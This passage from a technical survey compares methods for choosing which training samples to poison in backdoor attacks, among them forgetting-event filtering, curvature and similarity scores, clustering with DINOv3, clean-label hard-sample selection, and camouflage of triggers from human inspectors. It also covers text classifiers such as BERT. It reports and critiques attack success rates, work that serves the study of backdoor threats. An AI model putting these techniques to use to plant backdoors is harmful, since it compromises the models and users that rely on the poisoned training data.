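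An obvious way to use this would be to poison far more images than needed, train once and keep the most forgotten. It fails because a larger number of poisoned samples makes the trigger easier to learn. When the researchers raised the number, they got many more samples that the network never forgot, but about the same number that it forgot more than once. Their filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS) therefore keeps the pool small and changes its members:

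1. Draw P candidates at random to form a pool.
2. Train a proxy from scratch on the clean data and the pool, counting the forgetting events of each pool member.
3. Discard a fraction α of the pool, starting with the least forgotten.
4. Refill the pool with random candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, N times in all, and use the final pool as the poison set.

Suppose the pool holds ten images, A to J, and α is 0.5. After training, B has three forgetting events, D one, G two, I five and J one, while A, C, E, F and H have none. FUS discards those five and draws K, L, M, N and O to replace them. The next proxy trains on B, D, G, I, J and the five new images, and the counts restart from zero. B may now have no forgetting events, because its count depends on the rest of the pool and on chance as well as on the image itself. FUS may also draw A again later.

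As printed, the algorithm ends with a refill, so with α fixed at 0.5, half of the final poison set consists of random candidates that no proxy has tested. A later version reduces α each round, so that the last refill replaces only a tenth of the pool. Its mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher (0.923 against 0.916).

### What forgetting events save

Xia and colleagues tested FUS with the Blended trigger, using 10 rounds of 60 epochs each. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, optimiser and other training settings and uses them for the proxy. With FUS, the attacker needed 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples than with random selection to reach the same ASR on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 32% fewer on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. In the black-box setting, where the victim may use a different network, optimiser, batch size or learning rate, the reductions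 were 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 49% on ImageNet-10.

FUS takes about ten times as long as a single attack. For fairness, the researchers ran random selection 30 times and FUS three times, and compared the best run of each.

FUS raised the ASR by only 2 to 5 percentage points in the white-box tests on CIFAR-10, but it reduced the number of poisoned samples needed by a much larger percentage, because the ASR climbs slowly once it is high. With α at 1.0, FUS replaces the entire pool in every round, which amounts to random choice. At that setting, 1,750 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 0.970, whereas 1,000 samples chosen with α at 0.5 gave 0.977. An attacker who wants an ASR of 97% would therefore need over 43% fewer samples. At 500 samples, the ASR was 0.921 with FUS and 0.876 with random choice, and interpolating between the published values gives a reduction closer to 30%.

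FUS tends to choose images from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", it picked automobiles most often. But random sets with the same mix of classes did about as well as ordinary random sets (0.958 against 0.957 for trucks), so Xia and colleagues concluded that FUS's advantage comes from the individual images it picks.

### Curvature and the second version

Ten or fifteen full trainings are a lot of work for a few hundred images. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, extended FUS into FUS++, which discards most of the candidates with a cheaper test before it counts any forgetting events. The test measures how much the loss surface bends when the trigger t is added to an image:

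γ(x) = ‖ ∇ₓL(x + t) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the change to the pixels that would raise the loss fastest. If it is nearly the same with and without the trigger, γ is small and the loss changes almost linearly between the two versions of the image. Computing γ takes two backward passes through a trained network.

Images chosen by FUS had lower curvature than random ones. But the 500 images with the lowest curvature made a worse poison set than 500 random images, which Li, Xia and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. They then drew 500 images at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature, and this worked better than both random selection and the original FUS.

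FUS++ combines the two methods. It trains a proxy on a random pool, computes γ for every image, keeps the 10P images with the lowest values and draws a new pool from them. It then runs one round of FUS, for two trainings in total instead of the fifteen the researchers used for FUS in this paper. They report that FUS++ needs 50% to 65% fewer poisoned samples than random choice in the white-box setting and about 20% to 60% fewer in the black-box setting. They measured these reductions at the highest ASR that random choice achieved, where the curve is flattest and the reductions look largest.

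With the settings as printed, the FUS round in this procedure replaces only a tenth of the pool, so at least 90% of the final set is a random draw from the low-curvature images, and forgetting events hardly affect it. The introduction gives FUS++ a mean ASR of 0.923 on CIFAR-10, against 0.871 for random choice, but the results table lists 0.923 for the older FUS with fifteen rounds and a falling α. That FUS++ needs less computation is therefore a stronger argument for it than the reported ASR.

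### A mask over the whole training set

FUS sees only the images that happen to enter its pool. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, consider all of them at once. They give each training image a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker poisons the image and 0 if not, and solve

min over Θ, max over m: (1/N) Σ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ) + mᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ′; Θ), k) ]

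The mask m is a list of switches that must select P images, with none from the target class and the same share of every other class. The minimisation trains the proxy as usual, while the maximisation chooses the images whose poisoning would raise the loss most. Zhu and colleagues reason that a backdoor learned from difficult samples will also work on easier ones.

The maximisation sounds hard but has a simple exact solution. Poisoning image i changes the sum by

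ℓ(f(xᵢ′; Θ), k) − ℓ(f(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

so the attacker ranks the images of each class by this difference and takes those at the top. Take two frogs on which the poisoned version has a loss of 2.0. If the clean loss is 0.1 for one and 1.5 for the other, their scores are 1.9 and 0.5, and the mask selects the frog that the proxy already recognises well. After each update of the mask, the proxy trains for one more epoch without starting afresh. Fifteen updates cost about fifteen epochs, compared with 600 for FUS.

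On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the proxy, ResNet-34 as the victim and 216 samples poisoned with the Blended trigger, the ASR was 87.2% for the mask, 80.5% for FUS and 75.7% for random choice. With BadNets and 108 samples, the figures were 76.4%, 64.7% and 62.6%. FUS did much worse here than in its original tests, and sometimes worse than random choice. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues replaced each chosen image with its poisoned version, whereas Xia and colleagues added the poisoned version and kept the original. In Xia and colleagues' setup, a frog image would appear twice in the training set, once unchanged with the label "frog" and once with the trigger and the target label, so the two images would differ only in the trigger.

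At the lowest poisoning rate, 27 images on CIFAR-10, the mask brought no clear gain. The BadNets ASR was below 1% for all three methods. Zhu and colleagues suggest that so few samples with a fixed trigger don't carry enough information, whichever images the attacker chooses. That can't be true in general, because BadNets reached an ASR of 81% with 20 randomly chosen images in *Diversity Matters*. The patches or the training must differ considerably between the two papers, so it isn't safe to compare their absolute numbers.

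### Scoring without a full proxy attack

The methods so far train a proxy on poisoned data, and FUS does so to completion many times. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, criticised this cost as impractical for large datasets and proposed a score that needs only a few extra epochs. It is called representation distance (RD). As *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) describes it, RD compares the probabilities p that a proxy early in training assigns to a poisoned image with the vector e, which has a 1 for the target class and 0 for all others:

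RD = ‖ p(x′) − e ‖₂

The attacker prefers images with a large RD. With cross-entropy loss, p − e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, so these images produce the largest gradients at the network's output.

RD depends on more than the target class's probability. With three classes and the target listed first, an output of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives an RD of 1.21, while (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) gives 1.10. The proxy gives the target the same probability in both cases, but RD favours the image that the proxy confidently assigns to a single other class.

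*A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, by largely the same group as FUS, does without a proxy attack altogether. Its method, PFS, needs a feature extractor E, a network trained on clean data that turns each image into a vector, and scores an image by

sᵢ = cos(E(xᵢ), E(xᵢ′))

that is, by how little the trigger changes the vector. Taking the highest scores outright gives a poor poison set, as mentioned in the discussion of diversity, so PFS treats the score as a filter. It keeps the 10P images with the highest scores and draws P of them at random, the same design as in FUS++ with similarity in place of curvature.

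PFS beat random choice in all 72 combinations of trigger, network and data augmentation on CIFAR-10, and it beat FUS in 63. Its mean gain over random choice ranged from 4.4 points for BadNets to 8 points for a trigger that differs from image to image. Running FUS on the images that had passed the filter gave the best result in 69 of the 72 combinations. For Blended with random colour changes, the table lists the same random-choice, PFS and FUS results for all three networks. This is probably a copying error, and it could change only a few of the comparisons.

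The claim that PFS is 538 times faster than FUS comes from CIFAR-10, where PFS took 17 seconds and FUS took 9,150. The 17 seconds exclude training the feature extractor. With training included, PFS took 562 seconds and was about 16 times faster. Scoring images by their gradients in a proxy attack took 623 seconds, so PFS's speed advantage is mostly over FUS. However, an attacker can reuse the extractor for other triggers or download one. Selecting samples with an extractor trained on ImageNet also clearly outperformed random selection.

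### When the victim trains differently

A proxy attack picks the images that work best under the proxy's own training settings, which may differ from the victim's. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* measured how much this mismatch weakens the attack by comparing ordinary FUS with an ideal version that searches under the victim's exact settings. The ideal version had a higher ASR in nearly all cases, whether the difference was in the augmentation, the architecture or the optimiser. The exceptions were cases where the proxy's and victim's settings were very similar.

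The loss seldom cancels the benefit. FUS still beat random choice in every CIFAR-10 setting for which the paper gives exact figures. However, the loss varies and can be large. Li, Xia and colleagues searched with VGG-13 and the SGD optimiser. When the victim used the same settings, FUS raised the ASR from 0.834 with random choice to 0.906. When the victim used VGG-16 and the Adam optimiser with a high learning rate, the ASR rose only from 0.896 to 0.899, and one variant of FUS fell to 0.858, below random choice.

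PFS partly avoids this problem because its score depends only on the image, the trigger and the extractor. But similarity measured with one network may not matter equally for another. The main evidence that the score transfers is that PFS outperformed random selection on all three victim networks.

### Covering the whole range of images

The scores above rank images one at a time, and PFS and FUS++ leave variety to a random draw. *Diversity Matters* (August 2026) chooses the set as a whole. It uses DINOv3, a public image encoder, without any further training, to turn each image outside the target class into a vector hᵢ of length 1. The aim is to choose a set U that leaves no large group of images far from its nearest chosen one:

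minimise Δ(U) = average over all candidates i of [ min over s in U of ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖² ]

Suppose the vectors were the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and the attacker could poison two images. Choosing 2 and 11 gives squared distances to the nearest chosen number of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, an average of about 0.67. Choosing 1 and 2 covers only the group of small numbers and gives an average of 41.

Finding the best set exactly is again infeasible, so distributional feature coverage sample selection (DFCS) approximates it with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into clusters around their averages. DFCS makes one cluster for each image to be poisoned and picks the image closest to each cluster's centre. The attacker can choose the set before deciding on a trigger.

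The researchers compared DFCS with six other selectors, using ResNet-18 as the victim model and five runs each. The table shows the mean ASR in per cent. It leaves out two selectors, one based on high-frequency detail and the other on estimated influence. The influence-based selector had the highest ASR of the six in one setting (91.1% for BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet).

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned samples | Random | FUS | RD | PFS | DFCS |
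|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 20 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 150 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 93.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 100 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.2 |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 23 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 87.4 | 83.4 | 96.1 |
| Imagenette, Blended | 94 | 86.3 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 95.0 |

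On average, DFCS beat FUS by 8.7 points and PFS by 8.1. DFCS took 21 seconds to choose the images for CIFAR-10, compared with 43 for PFS, 354 for RD and 3,542 for FUS. Benign accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model throughout.

These are the developers' own tests, and the older methods did worse in them than in their original papers. PFS did worse than RD in five of the six settings, although in the PFS paper it did better than RD with all four triggers tested on Tiny-ImageNet. *Diversity Matters* replaces the original images instead of adding poisoned copies, which may put PFS at a disadvantage. The argument for choosing similar pairs was that the clean and poisoned versions of an image look alike to the network but carry different labels, and replacement removes the clean version.

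In further tests with BadNets and 20 samples on CIFAR-10, DFCS reached 97% to 99% on three convolutional networks but about 90% on a small transformer, and 86% to 92% when the victim used Adam instead of SGD. It fell to about 89% when the target was class 6 (frogs). The choice of images mattered most for that class, where RD reached only about 70% and random choice about 45%. With four other public encoders, DFCS reached between 95.5% and 97.0%, so it doesn't depend on DINOv3.

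The paper supports DFCS with a bound on how well a small set imitates the average effect of poisoning every candidate. For a set of P images, the error in a single small training step is at most

η · L · √Δ + η · M · Γ

where η is a scale factor, L limits how much the effect of poisoning can differ between images with similar vectors, and M is the largest effect of any chosen image. The remaining term, Γ, arises because clusters differ in size while every poisoned sample counts equally. If one of two chosen images represents 80% of the candidates and the other 20%, but each has a weight of one half, Γ is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

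The bound explains why spreading a small set of samples evenly makes the result depend less on chance. However, it treats matching the average candidate as the goal, whereas FUS and RD are based on the idea that some candidates are much better than average. It also covers only one step near a fixed set of parameters, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

### Hard samples or diverse ones?

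Xia and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Wu, Han and colleagues all look for samples that are hard for the network, but they disagree about what hard samples are like. FUS keeps the samples that the network forgets, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that networks trained on the samples the mask chose forgot fewer poisoned samples, and they link rare forgetting to a backdoor that generalises better. The images the mask chose had distinctive features and looked easy to remember. The lower forgetting counts may be a result of the stronger attack rather than its cause, since a network that has learned the trigger well is less likely to forget the samples that carry it.

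The scores might be reconciled if a poisoned sample is hard when its image is an especially clear example of its original class. The network can hardly learn to label an unmistakable frog "bird" without using the trigger, while a blurred frog could pass for a bird without it. The mask's score favours a low loss on the clean image, and RD favours a confident prediction of a single wrong class. Li, Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-curvature images were well centred and free of clutter. However, FUS tends to select automobiles when the target is "truck", which fits this explanation badly because an automobile already looks somewhat like a truck.

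Difficulty can't be the only thing that matters, because the 500 images with the lowest curvature didn't make the best poison set. Zhu and colleagues also found that the mask did worse when they removed its class limits. With BadNets and 108 samples, the ASR fell from 80.6% to 75.3% when the mask could select target-class images, and to 71.5% when it could also select any number from each class. But the mask produced a stronger attack than FUS even though its images within each class were more alike.

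A varied set of typical images seems to help, but variety alone doesn't. *Diversity Matters* tested k-centre, which chooses images so that even the most isolated candidate is fairly close to a chosen one. It therefore tends to pick unusual images, and its ASR was about 51%, far below that of random choice.

Two control experiments in the same paper roughly separate the effect of spreading samples over clusters from that of taking the image nearest each cluster's centre. Random images with the same mix of classes as the DFCS set scored 11.0 points lower than DFCS, and random images from each of the DFCS clusters scored 7.4 points lower. Spreading the samples over the clusters therefore gained about 3.6 points, and taking the image nearest each centre gained the other 7.4. The larger gain could come from typicality or from better coverage, because the image nearest the centre is both the most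 typical of its cluster and the most representative of the other images in it.

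## Choosing which samples to poison when labels stay correct

An attacker who can't change labels has far fewer images to choose from. On CIFAR-10 the candidates are the 5,000 images in the target class instead of the 45,000 outside it, and on CIFAR-100 there are only 500. The choice affects the result more than it does when labels can be changed, because the content of most of these images competes with the trigger.

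The exceptions are poor examples of their class. In the simple model used earlier, the push on the trigger's part of the score is 1 − p, so a bird with p = 0.30, which the network misclassifies as an aeroplane, gives a push of 0.70. That is 70 times the push from a typical bird and not far below the push from a mislabelled frog. The slides for *Wicked Oddities* give the example of stop signs, some of which a model can classify without the trigger and others only by relying on it.

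Attacks that change labels therefore seem to tend to work well with typical images of the original class, whereas attacks that keep labels correct should work well with unusual ones. In both cases, the content of a good candidate matches its label poorly.

*Wicked Oddities* tested this by ranking the target class's images by difficulty. It measured difficulty with EL2N, the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer (the RD formula from the last section, applied to a clean image of the target class). Four sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned with the fence-like SIG trigger, and the harder sets gave higher attack success rates.

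With the Narcissus trigger and 25 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged over three runs was 13.1% for easy images, 56.2% for random ones and 89.7% for hard ones. The random figure is well below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same number of samples, so this is another case of Narcissus doing worse in other researchers' tests. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 1.9%, 90.4% and 95.8%, so random choice already worked well there, but poisoning only easy images still made the attack fail.

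### Ranking the target class with a full proxy

Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, proposed three ways to find the hard images. The attacker trains a proxy model on the whole clean training set and scores each target-class image by its loss, gradient size, or number of forgetting events. Souri and colleagues had already selected images by gradient size in Sleeper Agent, because images with large gradients can change the network's parameters most.

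Unlike in FUS, the proxy never sees a trigger, so a single training run produces a ranking that works for any of them.

*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the three criteria with random selection. The table gives the ASR for each method in per cent. The 500 images are 10% of the target class on CIFAR-10, and the 100 images are 20% of it on CIFAR-100.

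| Selection | BadNets, CIFAR-10, 500 images | Blended, CIFAR-10, 500 images | BadNets, CIFAR-100, 100 images | Blended, CIFAR-100, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 53.4 | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| Loss | 52.7 | 59.4 | 17.8 | 46.6 |
| Gradient | 52.6 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 53.0 |
| Forgetting events | 71.7 | 71.1 | 59.4 | 63.1 |

Selecting samples by forgetting events worked best in all four columns. This is probably because a fully trained network fits nearly all of its training images, so their losses and gradients differ only slightly. The forgetting count also reflects which images were hard to learn during training.

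The effectiveness of the loss criterion seems to depend on the proxy. When *Wicked Oddities* repeated the criterion with its own proxy and 500 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR for BadNets rose from 45.0% to 87.6%, almost three times the gain in the table.

The advantage over random choice shrinks as the attacker poisons more of the class, and disappears when the attacker poisons all of it. With 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-100, half the class, BadNets reached 51.5% with random choice, 79.7% with forgetting events and 82.0% with the gradient.

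### Choosing with only the target class

All three criteria need images from the other classes to train the proxy. *Wicked Oddities* drops that requirement. Its attacker supplies only target-class images and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training process. The paper's examples of this setting are a plant-species dataset in which each supplier covers one region, and a face-recognition system to which each person submits their own photographs.

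Such an attacker can't simply download a classifier and compute the loss. A network trained on ImageNet has no output for "speed limit 120 km/h", so it can't give a loss for that label. It can still turn each picture into a vector, and the first of the paper's two methods uses these vectors to find pictures that look unlike the rest of their class. The attacker scores an image x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the target class:

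s(x) = (1/k) Σ [ 1 − cos(g(x), g(xᵢ)) ]

Here g is the public network and the sum runs over the k neighbours xᵢ. If k is 2 and an ordinary speed-limit sign has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with its neighbours, its score is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. A sign half hidden by a branch might have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, which would give it a score of 0.55. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.

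On the target class of CIFAR-10, this score had a correlation of 0.50 with EL2N, so it recovers only part of the information a proxy trained on all the classes would provide.

The second method uses out-of-distribution data, meaning images from outside the victim's task. The attacker mixes the target class with public images from Tiny-ImageNet, trains a proxy model on the mixture and picks the target-class images with the highest loss. The attacker can label the public images as a single class or keep their original classes. In the single-class version, the attacker uses only about as many public images as target images, because a much larger class would dominate training.

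The main tests used CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes as the target class. The table shows the ASR in per cent for a ResNet-18 victim, with 250 or 1,000 poisoned samples (5% or 20% of the class). The self-supervised network learned from unlabelled images, and the supervised one learned to classify ImageNet images.

| Selection | BadNets, 250 | BadNets, 1,000 | Blended, 250 | Blended, 1,000 | SIG, 250 | SIG, 1,000 |
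|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.8 | 78.3 | 28.9 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 78.5 |
| Self-supervised network | 86.2 | 98.8 | 44.6 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 86.5 |
| Supervised network | 90.0 | 99.3 | 47.7 | 67.8 | 81.7 | 90.5 |
| Public images, many classes | 75.6 | 98.5 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 65.1 | 88.8 |
| Public images, one class | 82.3 | 91.4 | 43.0 | 62.6 | 72.9 | 87.2 |

With the supervised network, 250 chosen images worked better than 1,000 random ones for all three triggers, so selection cut the number of poisoned images needed by at least three quarters. FUS and most of its successors achieved smaller reductions when labels could change. The method that needs no training also generally worked better than the other method on this dataset.

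Access to the other classes would have added surprisingly little. With 500 poisoned samples, the self-supervised network gave 91.7% for BadNets, 52.9% for Blended and 80.6% for SIG, against 87.6%, 58.2% and 80.8% for the loss of a proxy trained on all of CIFAR-10. (The paper's own comparison gives its method 66.5% for Blended, but that is its result with 1,000 images.)

The attacker doesn't need access to the whole target class. With 250 poisoned samples and the SIG trigger, the ASR was 68.9% when the attacker could access 1,000 images, 70.7% with 2,500, and 76.4% with all 5,000.

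The number of neighbours hardly matters either. With 500 poisoned samples and SIG, the ASR fell from 82.4% at k = 5 to 77.3% at k = 5,000 and 74.8% at k = 10,000. The target class has only 5,000 images, so the last two settings should result in the same selection. If they did, the 2.6-point gap between them is noise, and the paper's preference for a small k is based on differences not much larger than that.

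The choice of public network doesn't matter much either. With 500 poisoned samples, BadNets reached attack success rates between 84% and 94% when the samples were chosen using any of six image-only networks. Computing the same selection score with CLIP's image encoder gave 76.0%, still far above the 45.0% from random choice. The researchers suggest that CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, ignores small visual differences. The same weakness might limit Li and colleagues' CLIP-based methods on tasks with very similar classes, such as dog breeds.

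### Where the gains shrink

*Wicked Oddities* argues that Li and colleagues didn't show the full danger of an attacker confined to the target class. Its CIFAR-10 results support this, but sample selection accounts for only part of the difference. Even with 1,000 randomly chosen samples, BadNets reached 78.3% attack success, whereas Turner and colleagues needed more than 1,250 samples to reach 50% in nine of the ten classes. The main CIFAR-10 results in *Wicked Oddities* cover a single target class, so they don't show how much the choice of class contributed.

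On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the gains were much smaller. With 300 poisoned samples, or 20% of the target class, BadNets on ResNet-18 rose from 6.1% to at most 21.3%. SIG rose from 48.7% to 58.9% with the self-supervised network. The paper reports consistent improvements on this dataset, but its table includes several decreases. With VGG-19 as the victim and 75 poisoned samples, selection by a proxy that kept the public classes lowered Blended from 24.9% to 16.6% and SIG from 32.0% to 27.9%. This may be because a proxy trained to distinguish traffic signs from public classes such as cassette players and churches learns little about which signs are hard to tell apart.

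Gains were moderate on other unfamiliar subjects. On PubFig, where the target was one celebrity with 322 training photographs, poisoning half of them gave an ASR of 29.3% when they were chosen at random and 62.1% when the self-supervised network chose them. On a set of ImageNet sketches, SIG's ASR rose from 28.7% to 39.2%, but BadNets stayed below 3%, since selection can't make up for a trigger that the network barely learns.

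The images chosen by a convolutional network also made attacks on a vision transformer more effective. With 500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 11.3% to 47.2% for BadNets and from 35.6% to 45.0% for SIG.

On CIFAR-10, poisoning the oddest images of a class seems to do little harm to the network's accuracy on odd images in general, even though it then sees fewer of them without the trigger. With 1,000 images and SIG, overall accuracy was 94.3% when the images were chosen using the supervised network and 94.6% when they were chosen at random. Even if the target class accounted for the whole difference, its accuracy would have dropped by only about 2.5 points.

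Inspection may be a bigger problem for the attacker. Turner and colleagues' crude check had a person inspect the images with the highest loss, which are roughly the images that selection picks. Their labels would be correct, but the person would still notice the same patch on many of them. Random poisoning would scatter the patched images through the class. The paper reports no test of this check on selected images.

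### Selecting for camouflage as well as difficulty

Wu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) also wanted selection to make the trigger less noticeable. They propose three components that an attacker can combine. Component A selects hard images, B selects images that hide the trigger, and C changes the trigger's colours.

Component A extends the forgetting count by recording which wrong class the proxy predicted each time. The idea is that an image mistaken for several classes gives the network less content to rely on than one repeatedly mistaken for the same class. The printed algorithm is slightly different. It gives each wrong class a weight that falls as confusions with that class become more common, then adds up the weights of an image's forgetting events.

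Suppose the target class is "aeroplane", and the proxy mistook its images for ships 999 times, birds 99 times and cats 9 times. The logarithmic weights are then 0.50 for ships, 0.67 for birds and 0.83 for cats. An image that the proxy mistook for a ship six times scores 3.0, one it mistook twice for each of the three classes scores 4.0, and one it mistook for a cat six times scores 5.0. An image repeatedly confused with one rare class can therefore score higher than one confused with several classes.

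Wu and colleagues tried four versions that differ in how sharply the weights fall. Compared with plain forgetting events, the best version raised BadNets from 71.7% to 82.1% and Blended from 71.1% to 84.9% with 500 samples on CIFAR-10. With 100 samples on CIFAR-100, it raised BadNets from 59.4% to 80.5%. They report that larger triggers need weights that fall more sharply, but the evidence is thin, because the three versions they compared on a 24×24-pixel trigger were within about one point of each other.

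The same trigger is easier to see on some images than on others, so Component B picks the images that hide it best. For a black patch, it compares the pixels before and after adding the patch, and picks images that are already dark where the patch will go. For triggers that cover the whole image, it compares edges and textures instead, and tends to pick images with busy backgrounds. When the attacker uses both components, A picks a larger set and B keeps the images in it that hide the trigger best.

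Hiding a patch this way need not weaken what the network learns. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so it is the same whether the corner was dark or bright, and only its contrast with the surroundings changes. But the camouflage works only in the training data, because the attacker usually can't choose a dark corner in the images that later activate the backdoor. The only evidence that people would be less likely to notice the patch is example pictures and the similarity scores used to select the samples, with no test on human inspectors.

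Component C relies on human vision being less sensitive to blue than to green. For Blended, it weakens the trigger in the green channel and strengthens it in the blue one. For BadNets, it uses an alternating black-and-white pattern, which networks learn better than a plain patch, and applies it only to the blue channel. Wu and colleagues also adapted BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour shades in an image. With 1,250 poisoned samples, reducing only the blue shades gave an ASR of 68.6%, and reducing only the red ones gave 84.1%. The network therefore learned the trigger better from the red channel, even though changes to the blue channel are the hardest to see.

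The table shows what each component contributed on CIFAR-10, as ASRs in per cent.

| Components | BadNets, 500 images | Blended, 500 images | BadNets, 1,250 images | Blended, 1,250 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 53.4 | 34.1 | 52.0 |
| A (hard images) | 70.0 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 85.2 |
| B (camouflage) | 21.3 | 57.9 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| C (colours) | 38.7 | 60.5 | 45.6 | 74.8 |
| A and B | 67.5 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
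| A and C | 86.2 | 84.1 | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| B and C | 58.6 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 85.2 |
| A, B and C | 77.7 | 77.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |

Selecting hard images contributed the most in all four columns, by a clear margin in every column except the third, where it contributed slightly more than camouflage. Adding camouflage to A and C lowered results by 5 to 9 points, presumably because the images that hide the trigger best are often not the hardest ones.

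Camouflage alone did almost nothing for BadNets with 500 images but doubled its success with 1,250. Wu and colleagues suggest that a trigger resembling the image competes less with the image's own features. That explanation doesn't account for why the number of samples matters so much.

Chance may be part of the answer. For BadNets with 500 random images, the same paper reports 37.2% in one table and 20.5% in another. For component A, it reports 82.1% and 70.0%, and the second figure is no better than the first table's result for simply counting forgetting events. The advantage of choosing hard images over random ones is larger than these differences between tables, but the advantage of component A over counting forgetting events may not be.

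Wu and colleagues also report that Narcissus with component A reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 with only two poisoned images. They give no result for two randomly chosen images, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to the selection.

### Hard examples in text

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) applies the same idea to text. The attacker trains a proxy model, BERT by default, on the whole training set and records the probability p that it assigns to the target class for each text in that class. In the "Minimum" strategy, the attacker poisons the texts with the lowest p, which the proxy misclassifies most confidently. In "Above50" and "Below50", the attacker poisons texts with p just above or just below 0.5, respectively.

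The researchers tested four triggers: a fixed sentence, short nonsense words, a rewrite in Biblical style and a rewrite with a particular sentence structure. The data were film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST2) and comments labeled by people as hateful or clean (HateSpeech). They attacked BERT, two related transformers (RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and an LSTM, an older kind of network, which they trained from scratch. The poisoning rate was 2%, or 450 texts on IMDB and about 140 to 150 on each of the other two datasets.

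Across the 48 combinations, the mean ASR was 42.2% with random choice, 67.7% with Minimum, 55.2% with Above50 and 53.1% with Below50. Minimum had the highest ASR in half of the combinations. Confidently wrong predictions were more useful to the attacker than uncertain ones, as the calculation with 1 − p suggests.

The average gain of 25.5 points is probably too high. In six combinations, random choice had an ASR of exactly zero and the victim model's accuracy on clean texts was 86.0% or 49.9%, figures that recur across different attacks. Those models probably gave every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the gain is about 19.5 points. For the sentence-structure trigger, the random-choice results for BERT and RoBERTa on HateSpeech are identical to those on SST2, including accuracy, which looks like a copying error. On IMDB, which has neither problem, Minimum raised the mean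 ASR from 38% to 77%.

The hard-sample explanation therefore also holds for text, but not for every kind of network. Averaged over the published results, Minimum added 30 points on BERT, 42 on RoBERTa and 27 on DistilBERT, but only 3 on the LSTM. A mismatch between the BERT proxy and the LSTM victim doesn't seem to be the reason, since with the fixed-sentence trigger on IMDB, the ASR on the LSTM victim was 15.7% with an LSTM proxy and 16.0% with a BERT proxy. Perhaps the LSTM, which had no pretraining, classified the texts less well to begin with, so their content competed less with the trigger even in ordinary examples.

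The proxy matters more when the victim is a transformer. On IMDB, the fixed-sentence attack on RoBERTa reached 90.3% with texts chosen by BERT but only 5.0% with texts chosen by the LSTM, no better than random choice.

In text, Minimum may also succeed because some of the reviews that a good classifier confidently gets wrong have the wrong label in the original dataset. Poisoning those reviews would amount to a dirty-label attack that relies on existing labelling errors. Kirci and Gursoy don't report how many of the selected texts a reader would consider correctly labelled, so it is hard to tell to what extent these attacks are clean-label.

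Clean-label attacks are also weak against graph classifiers, which assign categories to networks of connected points, such as molecules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, attribute this weakness to the ordinary structure of target-class graphs, which overshadows the trigger during training.

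## How sample selection and trigger design relate

Most papers on selection take the trigger as given. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* calls its selection method, PFS, orthogonal to trigger design, by which it means that an attacker can add the method to most existing triggers at little cost. Li and colleagues also treat selection and triggers as two distinct routes to efficiency. (CLIP-CFE, their noise for erasing an image's content, likewise combines with any trigger.)

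Showing that sample selection and trigger design are independent is harder than showing that they can be combined. If they were independent, selection would help about equally with any trigger, and the best images to poison with one trigger would also be the best for another.

### Does selection help every trigger equally?

The clearest support for the independence of sample selection and trigger design is a Tiny-ImageNet test in the PFS paper, which pairs six selection methods with four triggers at a poisoning rate of 1%. The triggers are Blended, WaNet (which warps the image), BATT (which rotates it) and ISSBA (which differs from image to image). PFS, which favours images whose features the trigger changes least, beat random selection by 8.0 to 9.7 points for every trigger. FUS, which keeps the samples that a proxy model forgets, beat it by 4.9 to 7.4 points. The four triggers ranked in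 the same order under all six methods, and the ranking of the methods changed only where two were nearly tied.

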